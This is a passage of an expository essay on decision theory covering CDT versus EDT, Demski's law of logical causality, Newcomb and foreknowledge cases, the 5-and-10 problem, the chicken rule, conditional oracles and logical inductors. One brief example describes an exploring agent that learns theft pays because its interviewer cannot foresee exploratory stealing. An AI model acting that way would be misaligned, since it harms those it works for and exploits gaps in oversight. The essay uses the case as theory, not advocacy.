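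It is harder to find a counterexample in which a logical fact is the hidden common cause. The forum post *Is EDT correct?* asks for a logical fact that is plausibly upstream of both an agent's decision and something that ought to be unrelated to it. Its example involves a law of physics that affects both the agent's choice to chew gum and the number of planets. The logical fact is the law's weight in a prior that favours simpler worlds, which the agent does not know. The post concludes that the example fails because an agent that already knows how inclined it is to chew gum would learn nothing more about the planets by chewing.

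Demski (2018) called implementability the shakiest of his assumptions. He thought that requiring a single graph mostly meant giving both theories the same problem, though agents with limited computing power may have causal beliefs that conflict with their other beliefs. He also thought that limits could replace exploration, and that agents could usually achieve something close to ratifiability. Implementability is harder to accept because it is easy to describe a problem in which something other than the decision influences the action, such as the seed that the predictor reads. Demski kept the assumption because he suspected that the arrows in such descriptions point the wrong way.

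## Whether a prediction counts as a cause or an effect of the choice

Before he proved the theorem, Demski had proposed a rule for redrawing such arrows, the *law of logical causality*. It applies to agents that obey ratifiability. If conditioning on an event changes the probability that such an agent gives to its own action, the agent must treat the event as causally downstream of that action. In symbols, an agent that knows its mixed strategy *d* must place an event X downstream of A if, for some action *a*,

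P(a | X, d) ≠ d(a)

In *Mixed Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT*, Demski describes implementability as a form of this law. Other things may be correlated with the agent's randomness only if they are downstream of it.

Suppose an agent chooses by a random draw and knows it will one-box with probability one half. If the predictor foresees the draw, learning that the opaque box is full raises the agent's probability of one-boxing to 1, so the box's contents are placed downstream of the choice. If the predictor makes a separate draw at the same odds, the probability stays at one half and the prediction may stay upstream. The law has no threshold, so it also applies to a predictor that guesses the agent's draw correctly 51 times in 100. With the contents downstream of the choice, CDT then values one-boxing at $510,000 and two-boxing at $491,000.

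### How Demski reached the law

Demski began with a rule meant to combine the two theories and later recognised it as Jeffrey's ratifiability. Some problems have no ratifiable act, so he moved to mixed strategies. He took from Joyce a distinction between what CDT requires an agent to believe and what it requires an agent to do. On this view, deciding consists of forming probabilities for the actions, and the agent may then take any action those probabilities allow.

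He then gave an exploring EDT agent the same knowledge of its own strategy. Most of the correlations that had separated EDT from CDT disappeared, except where something foresees the random bits themselves, as Death does when he knows how the coin will land. If survival is worth 10 in that case, an undecided CDT agent values each city at 5, and an EDT agent values each at 0. CDT also gives 0 if Death's location is an effect of the choice.

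Demski therefore introduced the law as a repair, after asking what a causal graph would have to look like for CDT to follow EDT in the remaining cases. He admitted that the argument was far from watertight. A causal decision theorist can object that the law uses correlations to settle which way causes run, when that is what the two theories disagree about.

Under the law, not every correlate of the action is an effect of it. The smoking lesion remains causally prior to the action as long as knowledge of the strategy screens off the action from the lesion. Demski suggests that the answer may change if the lesion works like a trembling hand after the decision. Knowledge of the strategy then leaves a correlation between the lesion and smoking, so the law would count the lesion as an effect of smoking, even though it was present from birth. One can avoid this result by recording the decision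 separately from the resulting action and letting A stand for the decision. The law then no longer applies, because the decision has no connection with the lesion.

### Knowing the state of one's deliberation

One reader thought the law held simply because an agent knows which action it will take, and this knowledge screens off everything upstream. Demski replied that this was not quite right, because a rock-paper-scissors player who keeps changing her mind, as Alice did, cannot know which move she will make. But she can know that her deliberation is balanced in this way and give each move an accurate probability. This knowledge screens off everything upstream, so whatever is still correlated with her move counts as downstream.

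Without the distinction, no event would count as downstream under the law, because an agent that gives an action probability 1 keeps that probability whichever possible event it conditions on.

Some philosophers deny that an agent can have such probabilities. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, discuss the thesis that "deliberation crowds out prediction", meaning that while you are choosing whether to do something, you cannot believe that you are, say, 70 per cent likely to do it. They defend a core of the thesis and trace some of the dispute to differences in terminology. If the strong form of the thesis is right, an event cannot change a deliberating agent's probability, because the agent has none, and only an onlooker, or the agent at some other time, could apply the law.

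### Choices as a controlled trial

In *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)* (2018), Demski also argues from an agent's experiments. He describes implementability as the idea that an agent, by randomising, successfully controls for every factor except those involved in choosing the mixed strategy. He thinks the justification has to do with what the agent can learn. If it tries different actions to see what happens, any other parents of its action will look like children of that action.

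Suppose an agent plays 1,000 rounds of Newcomb's problem and lets a pseudorandom generator make each choice with even odds. The predictor has read the seed. The agent then plays another 1,000 rounds using electronic noise that the predictor cannot read, while the predictor keeps forecasting from the old seed. The table gives the expected number of rounds of each kind.

| Source of the choice | Action | Box full | Box empty |
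|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | One box | 500 | 0 |
| Seed | Both boxes | 0 | 500 |
| Noise | One box | 250 | 250 |
| Noise | Both boxes | 250 | 250 |

An agent that sees only the first 1,000 rounds seems to have an ideal controlled trial. Chance cannot explain why every forecast matched the choice, since unconnected forecasts would do so with a probability of about one in 10³⁰¹. Either the choice influences the box's contents, or something influences both. Randomising the choice normally rules out a common cause, so the agent concludes that taking one box causes it to be filled.

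With noise, the correlation between the agent's choice and the contents vanishes, and two-boxing pays $1,000 more on average. The agent could hardly detect that difference from its winnings, because the gap between the two averages typically varies by about $32,000 over 1,000 rounds. But it can see that the contents no longer correlate with its choice.

These rounds do not rule out an arrow from the choice to the box, because the choice might influence the box only when the seed determines the choice, just as a light switch works only when the power is on. To test this, the agent can let the seed produce a bit in every round but choose by random noise instead in one round out of ten. Over 1,000 rounds, about 50 choices will contradict the seed's bit. If the predictor still reads only the seed, the box will match the seed's bit rather than the choice in all of those rounds. The seed is then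 a common cause of the choice and the forecast.

Each override is an intervention on the choice, so the test is evidence against the original arrow from choice to box. But an agent that makes every choice through the seed cannot run the test. For that agent, the arrow correctly predicts what accompanies each choice the agent can make, and is wrong only about overrides. If the predictor can also read the source of the overrides, the box matches the choice in those rounds too, and the agent again sees a perfect correlation.

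Some learning algorithms respond to such correlations without modelling what causes what. A *value-based* reinforcement learner estimates the reward from each action and comes to favour the action with the higher estimate. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues prove that, in problems like Newcomb's, such a learner can converge only to ratifiable policies. If the predictor samples its forecast independently, using the learner's own action probabilities, the learner can therefore converge only to two-boxing. One-boxing earns more on average in the learner's experience only if the forecast also correlates with the action the learner actually draws.

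Demski acknowledges in Part 2 that the argument from experiments covers only actions that the agent keeps taking as it learns. Once the agent gives up an action, its later experience never tests the predictions implied by an arrow from that action.

### Two copies and the threat of a loop

A reader of Demski's posts objected to implementability with a case in which neither party predicts the other. Two copies of a deterministic agent are placed far apart, given the same information and each asked to choose an action. A rational agent that is uncertain what the copies will do believes that their actions will match perfectly. If each copy applies the law, it puts the other's action downstream of its own, but the two actions cannot each be downstream of the other.

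Demski replied that by CDT he meant an improved version that uses logical rather than physical causality. On that version, you should think of yourself as controlling a perfect copy of yourself. Carlsmith (2021), in *Can you control the past?*, illustrates this kind of control with a distant deterministic twin. You can make words appear on his whiteboard by writing them on yours. But the twin can say the same about your board, so the example does not establish the direction of causation.

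A follow-up comment pressed Demski on this. If your decision controls your copy's and your copy's controls yours, the graph contains a cycle and is no longer a causal model. The comment conceded that exact copies are less troublesome because there is only one relevant logical fact, namely what the shared program outputs. A single output node then replaces the loop:

A₁ ← output → A₂

Vladimir Nesov, commenting on Carlsmith's essay, gives another reason to identify the agent with the algorithm. An agent's policy determines how its instances act and can also determine which instances exist. This makes it more natural to treat the algorithm as the agent than to say that one instance controls the others, or that they all control each other.

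This repair depends on the copies being exact. The follow-up comment pointed out that two decisions can be logically correlated without being identical. For example, one program might cooperate if a certain distant digit of π is even, and another if the same digit is 0, 4 or 8. Neither has calculated the digit, and both treat all ten possibilities as equally likely. The first program cooperates with probability 0.5, which rises to 1 if the second cooperates. The second cooperates with probability 0.3, which rises to 0.6 if the first does. According to the law, each program should treat the other's action as an effect of its own.

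The digit of π is an obvious common cause to add. But conditioning on the digit also changes the first program's probability of cooperating, so for that program the law places even the digit downstream:

first program's graph: A₁ → digit → A₂

second program's graph: A₂ → digit → A₁

Neither graph contains a loop, but combining them creates one. The law can therefore produce a usable graph for each program only if the direction of an arrow may depend on which program is choosing. This is awkward for anyone who wants a single graph of logical facts for all agents.

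The commenter first gave *correlated equilibrium* as an example of correlated but non-identical decisions, then withdrew it in an edit. In a correlated equilibrium, a common source sends each player a recommendation, and no player gains by departing from it if the others follow theirs. A traffic light does this for two drivers at a crossing. The drivers' actions are correlated before they look at the light, but once a driver has seen green, learning that the other has stopped does not change what to do. The signal is an observed parent, so the law requires no arrow between the drivers. The problem remains if the agents know only the probabilities of a shared random source and not its output, as in the conditional oracles of the next section.

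### Prophecies caused by what they foretell

An ordinary predictor works from facts that precede the choice, but Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge* studies agents who have heard from an oracle whose reports are caused by later events. Gallow defines *foreknowledge* as knowledge that is at least partly about the future and is caused by the future events it is about. The law's proposal that the forecast is an effect of the choice can look like mere relabelling in an ordinary Newcomb problem, but it is true by stipulation for Gallow's oracle.

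Knowing the future does not mean that your choice affects it. Suppose you can pay $50 for a bet that returns $150 if a fair coin lands heads, and the oracle tells you that it will land tails. Using the coin's 50 per cent chance of heads would give the bet an expected gain of $25. Gallow holds the coin's actual result fixed, because the bet does not influence it, and concludes that betting would lose $50. The law of logical causality does not change this conclusion. The prophecy concerns only the coin, so learning how the coin lands does not change your probability of betting.

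The result is different if the prophecy is partly about the choice. In a case Gallow takes from Roberts, Santa has left one gift for you and one for your sister. One contains a toy and the other coal. You must put a purely decorative sticker on one of them, and the oracle announces that the gift with the sticker will turn out to contain the toy. Gallow's graph has these arrows:

Santa → outcome ← you

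outcome → oracle → you

The "outcome" records which gift holds the toy and which holds the sticker. Gallow draws the last arrow, from the oracle to you, in grey because you might choose without regard to the prophecy. If you do respond to it, the arrows form a loop from you to the outcome, then to the oracle and back to you.

A loop of this kind can have no consistent solution, or more than one. Suppose you put the sticker on your own gift if the oracle announces a toy, and on your sister's if it announces coal. Either announcement would come true if Santa gave you the toy, and neither would if he gave you the coal.

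You hope your gift has the toy. Gallow says you have no reason to put the sticker on one gift rather than the other, since the sticker cannot change what Santa has already done. Under Christopher Hitchcock's decision theory, you should put it on your own. The two theories differ in the point at which the prophecy is taken into account. Suppose you thought the four combinations of gift and sticker were equally likely before you heard the prophecy.

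- Gallow's order is to take in the prophecy first. Two possibilities remain: your gift has the toy and the sticker, or your sister's has both. They are equally likely. Now suppose that you put the sticker on your own gift, holding Santa's choice fixed. The probability that you have the toy is still one half, and it would be the same if you chose your sister's gift.
- Hitchcock's order is to suppose the choice first. With the sticker on your gift, the toy is equally likely to be in either one. The prophecy then rules out the coal, so you have the toy with probability 1. With the sticker on your sister's gift, the probability is 0.

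Whether a prediction counts as a cause or an effect of the choice seldom matters. *Operationalizing FDT* points out that in ordinary CDT, an agent cannot observe the effects of its action before choosing, because they lie in the future. An oracle makes such observations possible.

The law supports Hitchcock's view here, but for a troubling reason. Suppose you would otherwise choose by a fair coin toss. Once you have heard the prophecy, conditioning on the toy being in your gift raises your probability of putting the sticker on that gift from 1/2 to 1. The law then requires you to treat Santa's past choice as an effect of the sticker. Roberts argued for the same conclusion on the ground that putting the sticker on your own gift is a rational way to get the toy. Gallow assumes the conclusion is wrong.

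Suppose that over 1,000 Christmases, Santa chooses at random and you place the sticker by coin toss, whatever the oracle says. The oracle announces a toy in about 500 of those years. In these years, your gift contains the toy whenever it has the sticker and coal whenever it does not. But across all 1,000 years, only half the gifts you mark as your own contain the toy. The correlation in the announced years arises because the oracle announces a toy only when the sticker and toy coincide. The law makes no exception for correlations of this kind, which appear when an agent learns about a common effect of its action and something else.

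Gallow gives an argument that does not depend on foreknowledge. He describes two boxes that each contain $100 if a reliable predictor foresaw that you would take the left one, and $10 if it foresaw that you would take the right. EDT recommends the left box, while CDT is indifferent. If the forecast always matches your random draw, the law would make CDT recommend the left box too. Gallow thinks this advice is appealing because people confuse control over what they believe with control over what is in the boxes. He asks you to imagine watching a friend pay $90 to take the left box when you can see $100 in both. The friend seems to be wasting the money. An evidentialist can answer that if the friend had been about to take the right box, you would almost certainly have seen $10 in each box instead.

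Demski makes a similar distinction between belief and influence when discussing how an agent should choose among ratifiable options. Suppose a smoke-lover hates being one, and being one lowers its utility by 1,000. Abstaining may raise its expected utility by leaving it unsure whether it is a smoke-lover, but it remains one whatever it does. Demski concludes that an agent should not choose between equilibria as if changing its information changed its attributes. However, if a correlation persists given full knowledge of the strategy, he allows the evidence to change the causal graph.

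### What the arrow is supposed to describe

One can read an arrow from the choice to the forecast as a claim about the world, as both Gallow and Papineau (2025) do. Papineau explains why people can infer causes from correlations by appealing to systems of laws whose outside influences are independent of each other. On such a view, an agent can be mistaken about an arrow even if none of its own experiments would reveal the mistake. The seed was already a common cause before the overrides revealed it, so the law is false as a general truth about physical causes. But this view gives less guidance about the digit of π, because Papineau starts from probabilities over macroscopic quantities, and it is not obvious how to extend his account to a mathematical fact.

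Demski's argument from experiments better supports a claim about what an agent can learn. An agent confined to the seed cannot separate its choice from the forecast, so it loses no predictive accuracy by making one the parent of the other. Two programs drawing opposite arrows also seems less strange on this reading, because they are uncertain about different things when they choose. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* defends the related view that logical counterfactuals are more about one's knowledge of the world than about the world itself. Demski goes further, claiming that basically only one notion of counterfactual is available, the one that both CDT and EDT reach with enough introspection. XOR blackmail later made him doubt this, though he did not know where the intuitive notion of causation in that case came from or whether to trust it.

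The direction of the causal arrow between prediction and choice could also be a convention, which an agent adopts because it helps the agent choose better. According to Gallow, Huw Price thinks that decisions with foreknowledge should push causal decision theorists towards a subjectivist theory of causation, which such a convention would fit. We can judge the convention by how much the agent wins. Against a predictor that foresees every draw, an agent that follows the law wins the million in every round, and one that treats the forecast as fixed does not. Two-boxers reject this way of scoring.

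There is no such difference with the sticker. An agent that always marks its own gift gets the toy in about 500 of 1,000 years, and so does one that always marks its sister's. The first hears the welcome prophecy in the years when it has the toy, and the second hears it in the years when it has the coal. If marking one's own gift cost $90, an agent that followed the law would pay whenever it valued the toy at more than $90, without getting any more toys. Anyone who adopts the law for its results therefore has to restrict it, at least for cases where the agent has already observed an effect of its own choice.

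## Reasoning about actions the agent never takes

An agent needs an expectation for every action open to it, including those it will not take, whichever way the arrows in a causal graph point. If the agent can work out its choice in advance, EDT divides zero by zero when evaluating the other actions. Agents that reason by logical proof have a worse problem, because they can reach a definite but wrong answer.

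The *5-and-10 problem* shows this with a very simple choice. An agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe an agent that takes the $5. The universe is a program U that returns 10 if the agent takes the $10 and 5 if it takes the $5. The agent is a program A that has the code of both programs. It spends a long time looking for a proof of some sentence of the form

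if A takes $5 then U = x, and if A takes $10 then U = y

where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

### A proof that makes itself true

If the search is long enough, it succeeds and the agent always takes the $5, even though the $10 is plainly better. The argument for this relies on two facts about logic.

"If P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. So if the agent does not take the $10, the sentence "if A takes $10 then U = 0" is true, and it would also be true with any other number in place of 0.

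The second is Löb's theorem. It states that whenever Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, proves the sentence "if P is provable, then P is true", it also proves P. PA therefore proves this conditional only for sentences that it proves anyway, which is surprising because the conditional is presumably true for every P.

Now let P be the sentence "if A takes $5 then U = 5, and if A takes $10 then U = 0".

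1. Suppose that P has a proof. The agent's search then finds a proof with x greater than y, and the agent takes the $5.
2. U is therefore 5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because the agent does not take the $10.
3. PA can carry out steps 1 and 2 by examining the two programs, so it proves "if P is provable, then P is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

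Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The $10 looks bad only because the agent will not take it, and more thinking does not correct the mistake. People can also make strange predictions about options they know they will reject, such as "I'd have to be blind to take the $5". That does no harm when the rejected option is worse.

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that such arguments can confuse a sentence having a proof with the agent's search finding that proof. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, marks the steps that depend on this distinction and concludes that the agent must know a lot about the order of its own search. Otherwise the same reasoning would also prove that the agent takes the $10.

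He removes the ambiguity with a *halting oracle*, an idealised device that reports whether any given sentence has a proof in PA. For each action, his agent goes down a list of payoffs and records the first one that PA proves would follow, then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. Suppose the list starts with 0 for the $10 bill and 5 for the $5 bill. If PA proved that the agent does not take the $10, the agent would record 0 for the $10 and 5 for the $5, and so would not take the $10. By Löb's theorem, PA does prove that the agent does not take the $10, and the agent takes the $5.

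The agent could instead ask what U would return if some other program stood in its place. Benson-Tilsen accepts that this gives the right payoffs in his model. But he wants to understand agents that can deduce that something else in their universe is a copy of them, and a universe's code need not indicate which parts of it are the agent.

### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov proposed a remedy that he and Vladimir Slepnev called "playing chicken with the universe". In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, the agent has the code of A and U, a formal system S such as PA, and an oracle for what S proves. It follows three steps:

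1. If S proves that the agent will not take some action, take that action.
2. Otherwise, find for each action *a* a payoff *u* such that S proves "if A takes *a* then U = *u*". If some action has no such payoff, stop with an error.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

Suppose U is a version of Newcomb's problem that fills the opaque box by running the agent's program. From the code of U alone, S proves that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,000. If S also proved that one-boxing yields $42, it would prove that the agent does not take one box. Step 1 would then make the agent take one box, so S would have proved something false. This cannot happen if S proves only truths, so the agent takes one box. The same argument shows that it takes the $10 in the 5-and-10 problem. Step 1 is never triggered, but its presence in the code stops S from proving which actions the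 agent will reject.

Benson-Tilsen's agent gets the same protection if every list starts with the highest possible payoff. If the agent proved that it would not take an action, it would then record that payoff for the action and take the action. He proves that in his model no other search order guarantees the best choice. He still finds the rule unsatisfying, because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and it is unclear whether an agent that could edit its code would keep the rule.

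*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* argues that a spurious proof can avoid the rule by using a fact correlated with the action. For example, suppose an agent always pictures the number it is about to choose. It might be possible to prove from brain scans that the agent will picture a 5, without first proving that it will take the $5. If it took the $10, it would also picture a 10, which is a contradiction, and any payoff follows from a contradiction. However, the same premises prove that the agent does not take the $10. An oracle that covers everything S proves would report this, and step 1 would apply. The objection therefore works only against an agent with a limited search, which may find the spurious payoff first.

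### Modal fixed points

*Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* does without a separate chicken step. It uses provability logic, in which □P means "PA proves P". Let the sentence A stand for an action and O for the outcome the agent wants. The agent acts exactly when it can prove that acting implies the outcome:

A ↔ □(A → O)

Since A appears on both sides, we need a *fixed point*, a sentence that satisfies its own definition. If O is simply A, then A → O is provable, so the agent acts and achieves O. If O is "not A", PA could prove A → O only by proving that the agent does not act. The agent would then act, and PA would have proved a falsehood. So the agent does not act, and again achieves O. If O is always false, the agent cannot bring it about.

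With several actions and outcomes, the agent collects every provable sentence of the form "if I take this action, that outcome follows" and takes the action in the sentence with the best outcome. In the 5-and-10 problem, a spurious proof that taking the $10 bill yields nothing is harmless, because the agent also has a proof that taking it yields $10 and chooses by the best outcome. There may also be a proof that taking the $5 bill yields $10, because the agent does not take the $5. This proof is harmless too, since if the agent acted on it, PA would have proved something false. As a commenter on the post points out, the chicken rule is still implicit, because an agent that could prove it will not take an action could also prove that the action has a wonderful outcome, and would then take it.

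The method needs a finite list of outcomes, and every action must provably lead to one of them. If one action yields a reward only when PA is consistent and the other only when it is not, PA cannot prove that either yields a reward, and the agent falls back on an arbitrary default. The same commenter also doubted that the result should be called "logical causality", because it covers only the agent's actions and not questions like "what if π were 3?"

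A variant of the 5-and-10 problem defeats both this method and the explicit chicken rule. Suppose the $10 bill pays $10 unless PA proves that the agent will not take it, in which case it pays nothing. An agent that simply took the bill would get $10, but an agent that reasons in PA takes the $5. PA's axioms also hold in certain non-standard number systems, some of which contain an infinitely long "proof" of a sentence that PA does not really prove. The agent takes the $10 only in those non-standard systems that contain a "proof" that it does not, which triggers the chicken rule. The $10 bill pays nothing in all of these systems, so PA proves that taking it yields nothing.

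### Comparing the lengths of proofs

A spurious proof often takes extra steps through the agent's own code, while the correct payoff can be read from the universe's code. At a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) workshop, Scott Garrabrant conjectured that proof length might therefore distinguish real consequences from spurious ones. On this conjecture, if the shortest proof of "if P then Q" is much shorter than the shortest proof of "if P then not Q", then Q is what would really happen if P were true.

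*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives an agent two actions. Action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 otherwise, and action 2 pays 5. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that action 1 pays 10, and otherwise takes action 2. Since PA is consistent, action 1 would intuitively have paid 10. Yet PA proves that it pays 0:

1. Suppose the agent takes action 1. Its code then implies that PA proves "if A takes action 1 then U = 10".
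2. PA can check that this proof makes the agent take action 1. It therefore proves that U = 10, and hence that PA is consistent.
3. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. PA is therefore inconsistent, and the payoff is 0.

PA has no proof that action 1 pays 10, since such a proof would make the agent take action 1 and lead to a contradiction. The conjecture thus selects the wrong payoff. If the agent searches only for proofs up to length n, PA can prove both payoffs, but the proof of the wrong payoff has length of order log n, and any proof of the right payoff is longer than n.

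According to the post, the error is in step 1, which reasons backwards from the action to the successful search that caused it. In a Bayesian network, an intervention would have removed that link, but nobody had a comparable operation for logical facts.

In *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*, the modeller adds the facts that should stay fixed, such as PA's consistency, and then compares proof lengths under assumptions that contradict each other. If we assume that PA is consistent and that the agent takes action 1, a payoff of 10 follows in a few lines, while proving a payoff of 0 requires Gödel's theorem. This gives the right answer here, but the post has a later note that another counterexample breaks the revised version.

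*Counterfactual Induction* tries to build a whole system of beliefs from proof lengths, but the resulting values do not behave like probabilities. Suppose exactly one of four events must happen, and proof lengths give a value of about 1/2 to each statement that one of a particular three will happen. The values of the four such statements add up to about 2. Under any probability distribution, their probabilities would add up to 3, because each event appears in three of the statements.

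### Uncertainty and exploration

A real agent is never certain about its hardware, so its probability for an action may never be exactly zero. Demski and Garrabrant answer that an agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces the 5-and-10 problem can still go through the usual spurious proof within that 95 per cent. A conditional expectation can also be well defined without being sensible. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left of two paths and would take the right one only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. A damaged agent would do many other harmful things, so the agent treats going right as evidence of disaster and keeps going left, even if the right-hand path is better.

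Exploration supplies better evidence. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* explains that it serves as the chicken rule for agents that learn, because it provides data on what happened when simpler versions of the agent took an unusual action at random. In a repeated 5-and-10 problem, an agent that explores soon learns what both bills are worth. The agent must be unable to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those rounds as a special case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices.

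That unpredictability can make the data misleading. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an exploring agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. The interviewer may be unable to foresee a theft that happens only as exploration, or may see no point in punishing a one-off anomaly. The agent learns that stealing is profitable. But if it made stealing its policy, the interviewer would see that in the code and not hire it.

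### Conditional oracles

Jessica Taylor's *conditional oracle EDT* (COEDT) does not require the agent to explore. She noticed that the belief that keeps an EDT agent on the $5 is extremely unstable. If the agent takes the $10 with any probability ε above zero, then

E(U | takes $10) = 10ε / ε = 10

COEDT uses the value that this expectation approaches as ε shrinks to zero.

The construction builds on a *reflective oracle*, which answers questions about programs that may consult the oracle themselves. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) gives a precise definition, in which a question names a program, the bits so far and a threshold p. If the program is certain to halt with an output of 0 or 1, the oracle answers 1 when the probability of the output 1 is above p and 0 when it is below. When the two are equal, it may answer at random. This prevents a paradox when a program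 asks whether it will output 1 with probability above one half and then does the opposite. The only consistent solution is for the oracle to give each answer half the time. The random answers also mean that one cannot simply ask the oracle whether an action has probability exactly zero, so the chicken rule does not carry over directly.

Taylor's *conditional oracle* takes two programs and a probability p, and answers whether the first program outputs 1 with probability above or below p, given that the second outputs 1. She considers a finite set of programs that always halt, output 0 or 1, and query the oracle only with questions from a fixed, finite list. There are then finitely many possible oracles, each a complete set of answers to those questions. A probability distribution over them is *fully mixed* if it gives every oracle positive probability. The agent acts on the oracle's answers,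 so under a fully mixed distribution it takes each action with positive probability, and the conditional probabilities are defined.

For each fully mixed distribution, at least one distribution answers correctly about it. If a sequence of fully mixed distributions converges, and a sequence of correct answers, one for each, converges too, then the limit of the answers counts as correct about the limit of the distributions. Averages of such limits also count. A distribution is *reflective* if it is correct about itself in this sense. Taylor proves that a reflective distribution always exists under the finiteness conditions above, using Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which extends Brouwer's theorem to functions whose values are sets of points.

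In her version of the 5-and-10 problem, taking the $10 counts as a win and taking the $5 as a loss. The agent asks which action gives it the better chance of winning. Under every fully mixed distribution, the chance of winning is 1 given the $10 and 0 given the $5, so the correct answer is always the $10, and this remains true in the limit. The agent therefore takes the $10 with certainty under any reflective distribution, but it still has a conditional expectation for the $5, which it never takes.

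An EDT agent with an ordinary reflective oracle can hold any beliefs that agree with its own behaviour, including the belief that it takes the $5. COEDT allows only beliefs that it can approach through agents that take each action at least occasionally. Taylor compares this to *trembling-hand perfect equilibrium* in game theory, in which the players' strategies must remain sensible when everyone makes rare mistakes.

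### Infinitesimal probabilities

Demski at first suspected that a limit was too artificial to belong in a basic account of rationality. He changed his mind because of the philosopher Karl Popper's axioms, which take conditional probability as fundamental instead of deriving it from a ratio, and so allow an agent to condition on an event of probability zero. The axioms are in some sense equivalent to using *hyperreal* numbers, which include infinitesimals (positive numbers smaller than every positive real number), though Demski notes that he has not worked out the equivalence in detail. If an agent takes the $10 with infinitesimal probability ε, its expected payoff given that it does so is 10ε / ε, which is still 10, although the nearest real number to ε is zero.

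Allowing infinitesimal probabilities extends Demski's theorem that CDT and EDT allow the same mixed strategies. The proof divides by the probability of each action, which must be nonzero but can be infinitesimal, so the two theories agree even about actions whose ordinary probability is zero. The theorem's other assumptions are still needed. Demski had not shown that a ratifiable choice always exists, and he takes Taylor's existence result as support for ratifiability. Her result does not address implementability.

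The axioms do not settle what the conditional probabilities should be. Suppose, in the case of the two paths, that the agent goes right because of damage with infinitesimal probability ε, and goes right while in good order with probability ε². Given that it goes right, the probability of damage is

ε / (ε + ε²) = 1 / (1 + ε)

which is infinitely close to 1. The agent now has an expectation for going right, but it still expects a disaster. COEDT has a similar weakness, because its conditions leave an agent free to behave absurdly as long as it does so with vanishing probability.

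Behaviour in cases of vanishing probability can affect what the agent actually does. Taylor's basic construction handles only two actions, so for three she splits the agent into a chain of two agents. The first either ends the game, for a payoff of 0, or passes control to the second, which chooses a payoff of 1/2 or 1. Both want the highest payoff. Suppose that, except with a tiny probability ε, the first agent passes and the second would choose 1/2. In nearly all of the exceptional cases, the second agent would choose 1 but the first ends the game. The expected payoff given that the second agent would choose 1 is therefore close to 0, so the second agent prefers 1/2. The first agent passes because 1/2 is better than 0. As ε shrinks to zero, this becomes a reflective solution in which the agents get 1/2 when they could have had 1.

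Taylor had thought that fully mixed oracles would rule this out, but later added a correction. Oracles with more than two possible answers could handle a single choice among three actions, but the difficulty would remain in problems with successive decisions and in games where several players share a payoff.

### What only experience can show

A COEDT agent can evaluate the $10 bill by reasoning because it knows how the universe program works. In Demski's *scary door problem*, by contrast, an agent thinks that doors of a certain shade of red may conceal monsters that will destroy the universe if disturbed. It cannot tell by observing from outside whether they do. If the doors were safe, it would sometimes have good reason to open one.

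An agent that explores by opening each scary door with a probability of 1 per cent has about a 63 per cent chance of opening at least one of the first hundred. If the monsters exist, opening a door ends the universe. If the doors are safe and the agent never opens one, it may never discover what it is missing. No definition of conditional expectations removes this trade-off between acting well by one's present beliefs and being sure to learn. Demski argues that the 5-and-10 problem need not involve the same trade-off, though it would if exploration were the only source of good expectations. An agent can reliably take the $10 and leave the doors shut, but its beliefs about the doors then depend on its prior, so a good prior matters more.

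Demski also considers an argument that exploration is unavoidable even in pure reasoning. The argument uses *logical time*, which orders computations by what they can take into account, so that an agent's logical past contains the computations it can reason about. If an agent reasons about taking some other action, the argument goes, that scenario is a mathematical object in its logical past, so something sufficiently like the agent must have taken the action there.

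On this view, a COEDT agent learns from an infinite sequence of agents that explore less and less. Each belongs to some finite logical time, and the COEDT agent comes after them all. It does not need to explore, because it accepts that it differs systematically from the agents it learns from. Demski suggests that agents using modal fixed points do something similar, since in effect they explore only if PA is inconsistent.

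The argument is weaker for problems in which the payoff depends only on the action taken. In the 5-and-10 problem, PA proves from the code of U alone that the $10 bill is worth $10, whether or not any agent takes it. If the payoff depends on what kind of agent is choosing, the lessons of the sequence may not apply to the agent at its end. Demski thought one might construct a problem that exploits this difference but did not try to. Such a problem might resemble the security guard's interview, in which the interviewer treats an agent that steals only as exploration differently from one that steals as a policy.

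## Agents that learn about their own actions by logical induction

An agent that lacks the computing power to prove the consequences of its actions has to generalise from similar cases. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer observe in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) that the dominant theories of rational choice assume *logical omniscience*, meaning that an agent can perform every relevant computation before it chooses.

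A *logical inductor* drops this assumption. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of PA, and improves these probabilities over time. The sentences include claims about the results of long computations and about the algorithm's own probabilities. The algorithm resembles a market in which each probability is the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. The traders are programs that run in polynomial time. The algorithm sets its prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. P_n stands for the prices in round n, and E_n for the expectations calculated from them.

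Suppose an agent faces a sequence of decision problems and takes the action with the highest conditional expectation in each round. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* explains how this can fail in a repeated 5-and-10 problem. One trader starts with most of the market's wealth, so the other traders can't correct the prices it sets. It bets that the $10 bill will pay nothing if the agent takes it, and the agent therefore takes the $5. A conditional bet is void if its condition turns out false, so the trader gets its money back and places the same bet in the next round.

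### A sentence that triggers exploration

Two simple agents use exploration to prevent this. They are *LIEDT* and *LICDT*, the logical-inductor versions of evidential and causal decision theory. Both explore in round n if a certain sentence Sₙ is true. The sentence refers to its own price:

Sₙ ↔ Pₙ(Sₙ) < ε

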